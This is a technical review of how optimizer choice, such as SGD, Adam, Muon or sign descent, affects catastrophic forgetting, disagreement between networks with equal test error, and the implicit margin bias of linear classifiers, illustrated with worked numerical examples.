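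If an earlier task relied on w₂, gradient descent's detour would harm performance on that task for no benefit. Pascanu and colleagues think similar detours in a network spread its representations over more dimensions than the task requires, which would leave less capacity for later tasks and cause more interference between tasks. A non-diagonal preconditioner should avoid some of these detours, keep representations more compact and reduce forgetting.

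The argument is weakest in the step from detours to lasting changes in the representations. In the example, gradient descent undoes its detour by the time it reaches the minimum. Pascanu and colleagues believe that in a network the effects accumulate, and the lower effective rank under Shampoo is consistent with this. But a low rank alone does not prevent interference, because two tasks that use the same five dimensions can still disrupt each other. Their second experiment measured overlap between classes, which is more directly related to forgetting.

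Ruan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in rank when they trained image classifiers on ImageNet and language models on web text. Muon's hidden states had a higher effective rank than Adam's. Their networks were larger and learned from one dataset instead of a sequence, so both results can be right. Together, the results show that a non-diagonal preconditioner doesn't reliably produce compact representations.

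### Whether less forgetting is a stable property

An optimizer's ranking can depend on how researchers measure forgetting. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) trained small networks on two classes of MNIST digits, then on two others, and then repeated both stages. Each stage ended when running accuracy stayed at 90% for five steps. Networks trained with RMSprop retained by far the most accuracy on the first pair after training on the second. But SGD ranked first when the measure was how much faster a network relearned the first pair than it had originally learned it. Pascanu and colleagues report only retained accuracy.

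Results for Muon on language models also conflict. Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026), in *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, fine-tuned T5-Large on four text-classification tasks in sequence by training small matrices added to the frozen model. Average accuracy immediately after learning each task was 83.1% with AdamW and 83.3% with Muon. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen by 9.70 points with AdamW and 2.73 with Muon. Both optimizers learned the tasks about equally well at first, so weaker initial learning does not explain why Muon forgot less.

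Muon's updates in these runs were spread over about seven directions, compared with 1.4 for AdamW. This seems to conflict with the idea that more confined movement protects earlier skills, although a spread-out update does not necessarily produce a spread-out representation. On a second benchmark with eight more varied tasks, forgetting was below one point with either optimizer, and Muon did not reduce it.

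*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in a small GPT-2 model and 2.1 times as much in Pythia-70M. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from the fact that each Muon step has a bounded effect on a layer's output. This limit does not establish that Muon causes less forgetting than Adam, because Adam's steps usually have a bounded effect too. Establishing that would require comparing the sizes of the actual steps.

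*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Liu, Wang and Zhang pretrained GPT-2-small on the same web text with AdamW and with Muon, then fine-tuned both models with each optimizer on mathematics, instruction following and code. Across a range of learning rates, they compared how much each model forgot for a given level of skill on the new task. Fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gave the best trade-off in every case. Forgetting therefore depends on the pretraining optimizer as well as the fine-tuning one.

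Two GPT-2 models pretrained on the same text, one with AdamW and one with Muon, responded differently to the same fine-tuning. This supports the general thesis of Pascanu and colleagues better than their own experiments do. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the pretraining losses differed slightly, at 3.010 for AdamW and 2.974 for Muon.

### The gap between forgetting and fixed data

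Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution, and the networks are tiny by current standards. A larger problem is that the networks in the digit-pair experiment don't fit all their training data, so the experiment doesn't show which interpolating solution each optimizer finds. Adam's final network gets earlier digits wrong even though it was trained on them. It computes a different function from Shampoo's network, but it also fits the combined training set less well. The experiment shows that the two optimizers respond differently when the loss changes partway through training. A test on fixed data would mix all the digits, train a network with each optimizer to the same loss, and compare the networks' outputs on new inputs.

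*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) comes closer to that test. It compares networks that forecast financial time series, holding the architecture and data fixed. Changing the optimizer changed how a convolutional network responded to a recent shock, even when the forecasting errors were similar.

Pascanu and colleagues give another example that applies to fixed data. Powerpropagation, a method that Schwarz and colleagues published in 2021, replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), with α > 1, and trains φ. Near zero, changing φ hardly changes θ, so small weights tend to stay small while larger ones change more. An engineer can then delete many of the small weights with little loss of accuracy. Pascanu and colleagues note that gradient descent directly on θ can produce the same behaviour if the optimizer multiplies each weight's gradient by |θ|^β, for a suitable positive β.

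With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Suppose both weights start at 0.1 and the single training example is again the input (2, 1) with target 15. Gradient descent with very small steps reaches about (5.98, 3.04), while the modified optimizer reaches about (7.08, 0.84). Both solutions fit the example exactly, but on the new input (0, 1) they output 3.04 and 0.84. The modified optimizer is designed to move small weights slowly, which gives up some speed for a sparser solution. The example shows what a designer could achieve, but it is little evidence of how much SGD and Adam differ in ordinary use.

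### What this view concedes

Pascanu and colleagues do not cite Valle Pérez or Mingard, so readers have to infer how they would respond to the argument that optimizers tend to find the functions that fill the most weight space. They accept that the architecture limits which functions a network can compute, and that the data and the rest of the training procedure narrow the choice further. They could also accept that most solutions an optimizer finds do well on ordinary test images, but they would not accept that the optimizer therefore has little influence on everything else. Mingard and colleagues compared labels on test images from the same source as the training images, which cannot reveal differences in sparsity or later forgetting.

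One objection to this view is that researchers shouldn't build in biases by hand, but should let networks learn what they need from data. Proponents of the view reply that every training method already has biases, so it is better to understand and choose them. They admit that it is difficult to decide what to prescribe and what to leave to learning.

They also consider the objection that reparameterizing a model's weights, as Powerpropagation does, can achieve whatever a new optimizer can. They do not dispute this, but argue that some biases are easier to build into the optimizer, and that people who fine-tune a large pretrained model often cannot change its architecture but can choose how to train it.

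The function prior cannot predict the effect of training φ instead of θ, whether one calls the change a new model or a new optimizer. Suppose an engineer chooses the initial values of φ so that the weights θ start with the same distribution as in an ordinary network. Random weights then compute each function with the same probability in both networks, so both have the same function prior and the same Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent on φ still favours sparser solutions than gradient descent on θ, and this difference arises during training.

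## How much networks with equal test error disagree

If the architecture almost entirely determines which function a network learns from the data, switching from SGD to Adam should change the network's predictions about as little as retraining it from new random weights does. If the optimizer also has a substantial influence, switching should change them more, even when the test error stays the same. Researchers first debated whether the optimizer affects test error.

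### The dispute over test error

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that adaptive optimizers generalise worse than SGD. They constructed a linear problem on which the adaptive methods do little better than guessing. They also trained neural networks on four ordinary tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and two versions of parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence). They compared SGD and SGD with momentum against Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam, training each network from five random starts.

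The gap in test error was clearest on CIFAR-10. SGD reached 7.65%, while the best adaptive method, RMSprop, reached 9.60%. The results varied by less than 0.2 points between runs, so random starting weights can't explain the difference. The adaptive methods were ahead early on, but by epoch 100 SGD and momentum had overtaken them on both the training and test images, so part of the gap may come from the adaptive methods fitting the training data less well.

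The other tasks gave mixed results. RMSprop was close behind SGD on *War and Peace*. In one parsing task, SGD's best score on held-out sentences was 91.24 out of 100 and Adam's was 91.11. In the other parsing task, Adam was among the best on the training data but the worst of the five optimizers on held-out data. This result is the best evidence here for a difference in bias, because Adam predicted worse despite fitting the training data better.

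Choi and colleagues replied that such rankings depend on how thoroughly the experimenter tunes each optimizer. They say one optimizer includes another if the right settings make it approximate the other as closely as desired. Adam includes SGD with momentum. For example, with β₁ = 0.9, a large ε of 1,000 and a learning rate of 1,000, Adam behaves like momentum with a learning rate of 0.1. Early in training, a learning-rate schedule must also cancel Adam's corrections for starting its averages at zero.

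Adam, if tuned well enough, therefore can't do worse than momentum on the measure it is tuned for. Choi and colleagues accept that a realistic search might not get close to this, and they cite Wilson and colleagues as part of the evidence that it doesn't. But Wilson and colleagues tuned only the initial learning rate and its decay and left ε at its default, so they could not have found the settings that make Adam behave like momentum. Adam's deficit also disappeared when Choi and colleagues tuned more widely, and it shrank with decoupled weight decay, so the two-point gap on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about Adam in general.

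Equal test error doesn't show that two networks have learned the same function. A well-tuned Adam might match momentum's test error because it has become almost the same algorithm, or because it has reached a different function that makes equally many mistakes. Researchers have to compare the networks' predictions to distinguish these cases.

### How far two equally accurate networks can disagree

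Two networks that each get 11% of test images wrong can disagree on anything from none of the images to 22% of them. They reach the maximum only if they never get the same image wrong. On an easy task, the maximum is much lower because the networks make few errors. In the MNIST experiments by Mingard and colleagues, a network trained with Adam and one trained with RMSprop could disagree on at most about three of the 100 test images on average. Their agreement on the other 97 follows from their accuracy, so it isn't evidence that the optimizer has little influence.

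Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD, momentum, RMSprop, Adadelta and Adam, using the same starting weights and sequence of batches each time. The trained networks had similar validation errors of about 11%, but any two of them gave different labels to about 8% of the validation images. Im and colleagues point out that this is more than a third of the possible maximum, and conclude that the optimizers had found different functions rather than the same function with its weights rearranged.

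The networks also misclassified largely the same images, whichever optimizer trained them, as Mingard and colleagues found on MNIST. Two networks disagree on every image that exactly one of them gets right. Each network was wrong on 11% of images, so if two of them disagree on only 8%, they must both be wrong on at least 7%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on only about 1.2%.

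Im and colleagues don't report how often networks trained with the same optimizer from different starting weights disagree, so we can't tell from their 8% how much of the disagreement the optimizer caused. If two networks trained with Adam also disagree on 8% of images, switching to SGD has had no more effect than retraining with Adam. If they disagree on only 3%, the optimizer has probably made a difference.

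Comparing two optimizers requires a baseline even when both networks start from the same weights. Training can amplify small changes, so a slightly different learning rate might also lead to a different function. An experiment needs to show that networks trained with different optimizers disagree more than networks from repeated runs of one optimizer.

### Evidence from the weights

The main results of Im and colleagues concern the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. They calculated the loss along straight lines and across flat patches of weight space between the points that different optimizers had reached, and found a region of high loss between every pair of points.

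This part of the study did have a baseline, because the researchers trained with each optimizer from several starting points. The loss surface around the final weights looked much the same across runs with the same optimizer, but differed between optimizers. On both CIFAR-10 networks, the loss stayed low over a wider region around Adam's solutions than around SGD's. On a small MNIST network, however, Adam's low-loss region was the narrowest. The shape of the surface therefore depends on the network and data as well as on the optimizer.

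They also switched optimizers partway through training. Even when they switched after 150 of 200 epochs, the network reached different weights from one that kept the first optimizer, and a region of high loss again separated the two. Its training accuracy moved to the second optimizer's usual level within a few epochs. These results count against the two-stage picture that Pascanu and colleagues draw on, in which the optimizer mainly affects speed once the weights have settled into a basin.

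But these differences in weights need not mean different functions. Im and colleagues attribute the characteristic shapes to the overall size of the weights. In one case, the weights moved back towards their starting values when they switched from Adam to SGD. The consistency between runs also depended on batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity across a batch of examples. With batch normalization, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by the same positive number leaves its output essentially unchanged, so two optimizers can produce weights of different sizes that compute the same function.

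High loss on the straight line between two models' weights is also weak evidence that they lie in separate basins, because a curved path between them may avoid the high loss. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found such a path between their AdamW and Muon models.

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, used curved paths to compare SGD with L-BFGS. L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, estimates the curvature of the loss from recent changes in the gradient and uses the estimate to choose a direction. Their version then searched along that direction for the best step size. The method resembles the full curvature correction in the previous section.

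Yu and Morozov trained four small networks on MNIST: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. They started each optimizer from 75 random settings and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. L-BFGS reached much lower training losses than SGD, but when they let it keep training, it overfitted on every network except the autoencoder. When they used the weights from the point of lowest test loss, the two optimizers performed similarly on the test images.

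They then looked for low-loss paths between pairs of solutions from the same optimizer. Each path began as a straight line, and an algorithm bent it by adding ten adjustable sine waves. Pairs of SGD solutions had lower barriers between them than pairs of L-BFGS solutions on every network except the autoencoder, even with early stopping. L-BFGS weights also tended to lie further from the common centre of all the solutions.

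The separation between the two groups depended on when training stopped. Early-stopped SGD solutions and fully trained L-BFGS solutions formed separate clusters for all four networks. When both groups used early stopping, the clusters nearly merged for the fully connected and convolutional networks but remained separate for the other two. Much of the difference for the first two networks therefore came from how closely L-BFGS had fitted the training data.

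Yu and Morozov had plenty of repeated runs, but they did not measure how often the networks' predictions disagreed. Their comparison also changes the batch size along with the optimizer, because SGD used 64 images at each step while L-BFGS used the whole training set. Some of the difference in the weights could therefore come from batch noise instead of L-BFGS's use of curvature.

### A comparison with repeated runs

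*Same Error, Different Function* provides the missing baseline for predictions by comparing networks that forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks. The networks predict how much each stock's price will move on the next trading day from its volatility on the previous 100 days. The data cover 2000 to 2024, with about 2.3 million observations for training and 564,795 later ones for testing.

The researchers used three optimizers, SGD, Adam and Muon, to train four architectures: a multilayer perceptron (a plain fully connected network), a convolutional network, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and a transformer (the design behind most language models). They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each of the twelve combinations, then trained each combination thirteen times.

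The models had nearly the same test error. The researchers divided the mean squared error by the variance of the target, so a model that always predicted the average would score about 1. The neural networks' average scores ranged from 0.5747 to 0.5905, and a simple linear model did better than all of them, at 0.5671. Only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differed by a statistically clear amount. Failing to find a difference does not prove equality, so the researchers also tested for equivalence and confirmed that 31 pairs had average scores within 0.005 of each other.

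To compare the predictions of two networks f and g, they calculated the root-mean-square distance over the N test observations:

D(f, g) = √[(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²]

They averaged this distance over pairs of runs with the same optimizer, and then over pairs in which each network had a different optimizer. For Adam and Muon, the average distances were:

| Architecture | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | One Adam, one Muon |
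|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 |
| Convolutional | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 |
| LSTM | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 |

Changing the optimizer changed the predictions somewhat more than rerunning either optimizer did. The reruns give a baseline distance for each optimizer. For the perceptron, the distance between optimizers was 2.08 times the average of the two baselines and 1.35 times the larger one. For the transformer, these ratios were 1.13 and 1.08.

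The two ratios measure different things. Suppose that on some input, networks trained with optimizer A output −1 in half the runs and +1 in the rest, while those trained with optimizer B always output 0. The average distance is 1 between two independent A runs, 0 between two B runs, and 1 between an A run and a B run. The distance between optimizers is therefore twice the average of the two same-optimizer baselines and equal to the larger one. Comparing it with the average shows that the optimizers produce different distributions over functions, even though their average outputs are the same. Comparing it with the larger baseline shows whether switching optimizers changes the predictions more than retraining with the less consistent optimizer does.

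Two optimizers count as different here if the 95% interval for the ratio lies entirely above one. They differed in eleven of the twelve comparisons by the first standard, but in only four by the second. The researchers did not adjust these intervals for the number of comparisons. SGD was often the less consistent optimizer, especially with the convolutional network and the LSTM. Two LSTMs trained with SGD typically disagreed more than one trained with SGD and one trained with Adam. The optimizers therefore usually produced different distributions of networks, but an engineer who switched optimizers would often have seen no more change than from retraining with SGD.

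### When the starting point and data order are the same

In a more tightly controlled experiment, the researchers trained every combination from the same three sets of starting weights and presented the data in the same order in every run. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, two networks that differed only in their optimizer configuration were at least 1.3 times as far apart as networks trained with either optimizer from different starting weights. The largest ratio was 7.8, for Adam and Muon on the perceptron. The ratio for the same two optimizers on the transformer was 1.01.

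The ratio of 7.8 is high mainly because the baseline fell from 0.0400 in the thirteen-run experiment to 0.0070 in this one. The distance between Adam and Muon barely changed, from 0.0539 to 0.0548. The most likely reason for the lower baseline is that the earlier runs also shuffled the data differently each time, although differences in training length may have contributed. The controlled experiment shows that the choice of optimizer mattered more than the starting weights, but not that it mattered 7.8 times as much as everything that normally varies when someone retrains a network.

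The experiment also did not equalise the training loss. On the perceptron, the final training error was 0.439 with SGD, 0.447 with Adam and 0.450 with Muon. Each optimizer had its own learning rate and weight decay, and none of the networks came close to fitting every example. The results therefore concern different functions with similar test error, not different interpolating solutions.

Changing only the learning rate can move predictions about as far as changing the optimizer. A perceptron trained with SGD was trained for 20 more epochs, once at the same learning rate and once at a tenth of it, and the two resulting versions were 0.0555 apart. In the controlled experiment, networks of the same architecture trained with SGD and Adam were 0.0593 apart.

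The researchers ran this test to find out why optimizers reach different solutions. For a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature, a gradient-descent step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so a large learning rate keeps gradient descent out of sharply curved regions. When the researchers cut the learning rate, the largest curvature rose to about 85, compared with about 29 in the unchanged run, and the training error fell further. The original learning rate had apparently kept the network from reaching sharper solutions that fit the training data better. Adam and Muon responded weakly or inconsistently, so this explanation works best for SGD.

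### The size of the difference and its consequences

In the controlled experiment, the distance between two optimizers' predictions was 5.0% to 16.7% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of the typical error. The most extreme case was the perceptron trained with SGD and with Adam, where the typical errors differed by 0.00002 and the predictions were 0.0593 apart.

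Networks trained with different optimizers still made mostly similar predictions. Their forecast errors had correlations between 0.986 and 0.999, but this overstates the agreement because all the errors include the same unpredictable price movements. It is more informative to compare the differences between forecasts with how much the forecasts themselves vary. If the forecasts are well calibrated, their standard deviation is about 0.54, so the largest distance between two optimizers' forecasts, 0.1055, is about a fifth of it. This fits a weaker version of the architecture view, in which the data and architecture determine most of the function and the optimizer changes some details.

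The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each of the previous 100 days mattered. LSTMs trained with Adam relied more on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave noticeable weight to a band of earlier days. The researchers summarised this measure over all thirteen runs, so this difference is unlikely to come from one unusual network.

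They also tested whether the differences would affect investment decisions. Each day, they sorted the stocks into five groups by predicted volatility and built a portfolio from each group, with equal amounts of every stock. On test data from May 2020 to December 2024, the high-volatility portfolio replaced 16.5% of its holdings per day when based on the SGD perceptron and 10.7% when based on the Muon perceptron. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 0.849 and 0.850 before trading costs. The SGD portfolio therefore required about 54% more trading for almost the same result.

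This comparison used only one trained network for each combination of architecture and optimizer, so it lacks the baseline that the distance measurements had. Two perceptrons trained with SGD might also lead to different amounts of trading. The optimizer that led to the least trading also depended on the architecture. It was Muon for the perceptron and SGD for the convolutional network and the LSTM.

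## Linear models, where each optimizer's solution can be calculated

Experiments on trained networks rarely isolate the optimizer's effect completely. In a small linear model, two optimizers can start from the same weights and both fit the data exactly, and the weights each one reaches can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

In the two-weight model from the first section, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights again start at zero. The only training example is now the input (1, 2) with target 5, and the loss is half the squared error. With small steps, gradient descent fits the example at w = (1, 2), and sign descent fits it at w = (5/3, 5/3).

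On the new input (3, −2), the first solution outputs 3 − 4 = −1 and the second outputs 5 − 10/3 = 5/3. If the sign of the output decides the class, the two models give opposite labels even though only the update rule differed. The directions (1, 2) and (1, 1) are 18.4 degrees apart, so the models disagree on about 10% of inputs drawn uniformly from all directions.

This example does not refute the view that the architecture mostly determines which function is learned. Among random weights that classify (1, 2) as positive, about half also classify (3, −2) as positive, so the choice of optimizer can easily determine that label.

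Sign descent's solution also depends on the coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the training input becomes (√5, 0), sign descent changes only the first weight and learns the same function as gradient descent. Gradient descent learns that function in both sets of coordinates.

### Steepest descent under a norm

Gradient descent and sign descent both follow a rule called steepest descent, which picks the update that lowers the loss most for its size. They differ in how they measure size, that is, in their norm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, define the update v, for a gradient g, as the one that minimises

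⟨g, v⟩ + ½‖v‖²

The first term is the approximate change in the loss, and the second penalises large updates. In the example, an update (v₁, v₂) lowers the loss in proportion to v₁ + 2v₂. The best update of size one depends on the norm:

| Norm | Size of an update | Best update | v₁ + 2v₂ | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squares | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | Gradient descent |
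| ℓ∞ | Largest absolute entry | (1, 1) | 3 | Sign descent |
| ℓ1 | Sum of absolute entries | (0, 1) | 2 | Coordinate descent |

Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, so it fits the example with weights (0, 2.5). For a matrix of weights, the spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the best update is UVᵀ, the step that Spectral GD takes. The formula above also scales each step by the size of the gradient, but sign descent and Spectral GD, as defined in the first section, omit this scaling.

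Each optimizer in the example reaches the solution that is smallest in its own norm. The point (1, 2) has a smaller ℓ2 norm than (5/3, 5/3), 2.24 compared with 2.36, but a larger ℓ∞ norm, 2 compared with 1.67. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that gradient descent with squared error always reaches the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm if the weights start at zero. Every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights are too, and the only interpolating solution of that form is the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. The learning rate, momentum and batch size don't change which solution it reaches.

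The rule can fail for other norms. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with three weights and two training inputs, (1, 1, 1) with target 1 and (1, 2, 0) with target 10. They used steepest descent under the ℓ4/3 norm, which lies between ℓ1 and ℓ2. The solution depended on the learning rate, and even infinitesimal steps did not lead to the solution with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm.

### The margin each optimizer maximises

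The choice of optimizer also matters with a classification loss. Suppose the example (1, 2) has the label "positive" and the loss is e^(−(w₁ + 2w₂)). No finite weights bring this loss to zero, so training keeps increasing them, and only their direction affects the predicted labels. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2) and sign descent moves them along (1, 1). As a result, gradient descent's solution labels (3, −2) negative, while sign descent's labels it positive.

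Theorists study this situation on linearly separable data, which some linear model classifies without error. The margin of such a model is its smallest absolute output on any training example, divided by the norm of its weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that under gradient descent, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, whatever the starting weights. The result requires a small enough learning rate and a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy.

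The exponential tail explains why a margin appears. If two examples have outputs of 10 and 12 on the correct side, the first counts about 7 times (e²) as much in the gradient. Once the model's weights have doubled, the outputs are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55 (e⁴). Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the gradient's direction, and gradient descent keeps moving the boundary away from them.

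Gunasekar and colleagues extended the theorem to steepest descent under any norm, for the exponential loss and bounded step sizes. Each version maximises the margin in its own norm. The one-point example agrees:

| Margin | Direction (1, 2), gradient descent | Direction (1, 1), sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| ℓ∞ | 2.5 | 3 |

These margins also measure how far an input must move before its label changes. The ℓ2 margin is the ordinary distance from the training input to the boundary. The ℓ∞ margin is the smallest total change to the features that reaches the boundary. For the direction (1, 2), lowering x₂ by 2.5 is enough, while for (1, 1) the changes must total 3. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses this connection to show that each form of steepest descent finds a linear classifier that is maximally robust under a matching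 measure of input change.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that a large ℓ2 margin can also explain why gradient descent generalises, because standard bounds guarantee a lower test error when the margin is large. Gradient descent and sign descent maximise different margins, and either may suit a particular dataset, so this does not make gradient descent better in general.

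### Adam and Muon

Soudry and colleagues noticed that Adam did not follow their theorem. On a small two-dimensional dataset with one coordinate multiplied by 20, Adam separated the classes, but after two million epochs it still had not reached the boundary with the largest ℓ2 margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam with ε set to zero maximises the ℓ∞ margin, as sign descent does. Their proof assumes that every step uses the full dataset, that β₁ is no larger than β₂, and that the learning rate shrinks towards zero slowly enough for its sum over all steps to be infinite.

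The proof depends on the running averages tracking the gradient closely. As the learning rate shrinks, the weights change less between steps, so m approaches the current gradient and √v approaches its absolute value. Their ratio therefore approaches the sign of the gradient.

*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves the same result for problems with more than two classes, where the weights form a matrix. It also proves that spectral descent (Spectral GD above) maximises the margin in the spectral norm. The abstract of a later version, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, includes Muon among the methods covered. But *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), which concerns cases where Muon loses this bias, notes that the earlier results assume exact orthogonalization, which Muon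 only approximates in practice.

In a matrix version of the one-point example, all three methods learn weights in different directions. The input is a 2 × 2 matrix, and the model multiplies each entry by its own weight and adds the results. The only training example has a positive label and rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). Starting from zero, gradient descent moves along this matrix, sign descent along the matrix of ones, and Spectral GD along the identity matrix. For a new input with rows (1, −2) and (−1, 1), using these three matrices as weights gives outputs of −4.75, −1 and 2, so only Spectral GD predicts the positive class.

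### How long the starting point matters

The margin theorems describe the limit of endless training, where the starting weights no longer matter. If gradient descent starts at (0, 5) in the classification example with a learning rate of 1, the weights after a million steps are about (1.09, 7.17). The ratio of w₂ to w₁ is then still 6.6, far from the limiting ratio of 2. Bringing it down to 2.5 would take about 2 × 10²⁵ steps, because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. Sign descent does not slow down this way. From the same start, with a learning rate of 0.001, it reaches (100, 105) after 100,000 steps.

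The proven rates show the same contrast. Soudry and colleagues found that under gradient descent, the gap to the largest margin shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, even though the loss falls like 1/t. Zhang and colleagues proved a rate of about t^(−1/3) for Adam with a suitable learning-rate schedule, and Fan and colleagues proved about t^(−1/2) for sign descent and spectral descent.

Real training may therefore stop far from gradient descent's limit. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. Mingard and colleagues stopped training much sooner after their networks fitted the data, so the margin theorems may not describe the functions they counted.

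### Conditions that change the answer

The result for Adam depends on ε being zero. *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) proved that with a positive ε, Adam eventually favours a large ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does. This is because the gradient entries become much smaller than ε, and Adam then turns into gradient descent with momentum, as described in the first section.

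In practice, "eventually" can mean a very large number of steps. In the one-point classification example, Adam without its running averages, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, increases both weights at nearly the same rate until they are close to 6, after about 6,000 steps. The gradient entries are then about as small as ε, and the weights start to move in the direction (1, 2). In exact arithmetic, the predicted label of (3, −2) would flip after about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps, but double-precision arithmetic would round the updates to zero before then.

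Simulations match these results. Zhang and colleagues generated ten datasets, each with 50 random inputs and random labels, and chose the one on which the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solutions differed most. Over a million steps, Adam approached the largest ℓ∞ margin whether ε was 0 or 10⁻⁸. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Adam first approached the ℓ∞ solution and later shifted towards the ℓ2 one.

The ℓ∞ result therefore describes Adam better than the ℓ2 result does when ε has its default value, but not when ε is large. When ε is 1,000, which makes Adam imitate momentum, the ℓ2 bias is present from the start. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) shows more exactly that, for a model with d weights, Adam lowers the loss nearly as fast as sign descent as long as the absolute gradient entries add up to much more than dε.

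Batch size can also change Adam's bias. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one training example per step reaches the ℓ2 solution instead of the ℓ∞ one. This happens because Adam then averages the squares of single-example gradients rather than of the full-batch gradient. Suppose one example contributes a gradient of (0.7, 0.7) and another (0.3, −0.3). Their average is (0.5, 0.2), and full-batch Adam scales these unequal entries to about the same size. But within each single-example gradient, the two entries are equal in size, so per-sample Adam divides both weights' steps by the same number, and the steps keep the relative sizes they would have under SGD with momentum.

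On most datasets, per-sample Adam maximises neither standard margin. When β₂ is close to 1, it approximately maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the data. Signum (sign descent with momentum) reaches the ℓ∞ max-margin solution at any batch size. This difference matters because most existing theory assumes full batches, as *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) points out, while engineers train networks on small ones.

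Weight decay stops the weights from growing without limit. In AdamW, the gradient-based step changes a weight by about η, while decay shrinks it by ηλ|θ|, so the two balance when |θ| = 1/λ. Xie and Li, in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), proved that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the loss minimisation problem in which the ℓ∞ norm of the weights is at most 1/λ. A KKT point satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum but may not be the best solution.

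With λ = 0.1, the classification example ends near (10, 10), again in the direction (1, 1). In the squared-error example, though, (1, 2) and (5/3, 5/3) both lie within the limit and have zero loss, so the theorem does not determine which one AdamW would reach.

*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) approximates Adam's separate steps with a smooth path that includes a correction for the step size. The correction involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, slightly modified by ε. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, it either pushes this sum down or, more typically, hinders its reduction. In the one-point example, the correction cannot change the direction because each optimizer moves along a straight line. With several data points, the path can bend, so the learning rate can affect which solution Adam approaches.

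Gunasekar and colleagues found no fixed margin that AdaGrad maximizes. AdaGrad scales its steps using the sum of past squared gradients. On separable data this sum stays finite, so the first few gradients permanently affect the relative step sizes. The final direction of the weights can therefore depend on their starting values and the learning rate.

### A dataset on which Adam fails, and one on which SGD fails

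In Wilson and colleagues' linear problem, the labels are +1 and −1, with somewhat more positives than negatives. The first feature equals the label, so a model needs only that one. The next two features always equal 1. Each positive example also has one feature that appears in no other example, and each negative example has five. These features all equal 1.

Suppose there are six positive and four negative training examples, and the loss is squared error. At the start, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the sum, over examples, of the feature times the label. This sum is 10 for the informative feature, 2 for each constant feature, and +1 or −1 for each unique feature. Adaptive methods give every weight the same magnitude despite these differences. If that magnitude is w, the model's output is (1 + 2 + 1)w = 4w for a positive training example and (−1 + 2 − 5)w = −4w for a negative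 one, so it fits every label exactly when w = 1/4.

The unique features of a new example never appeared in training, so their weights are still zero. The output is therefore (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 for a new positive and (−1 + 2)/4 = 0.25 for a new negative. The two constant features outweigh the informative one, so the model classifies every new example as positive. If the classes are almost balanced, its error is close to 50%. SGD gives the informative feature a weight of about 0.76 and each constant feature about 0.09. Its outputs are 0.93 for a new positive and −0.58 for a new negative, so it classifies every new example correctly.

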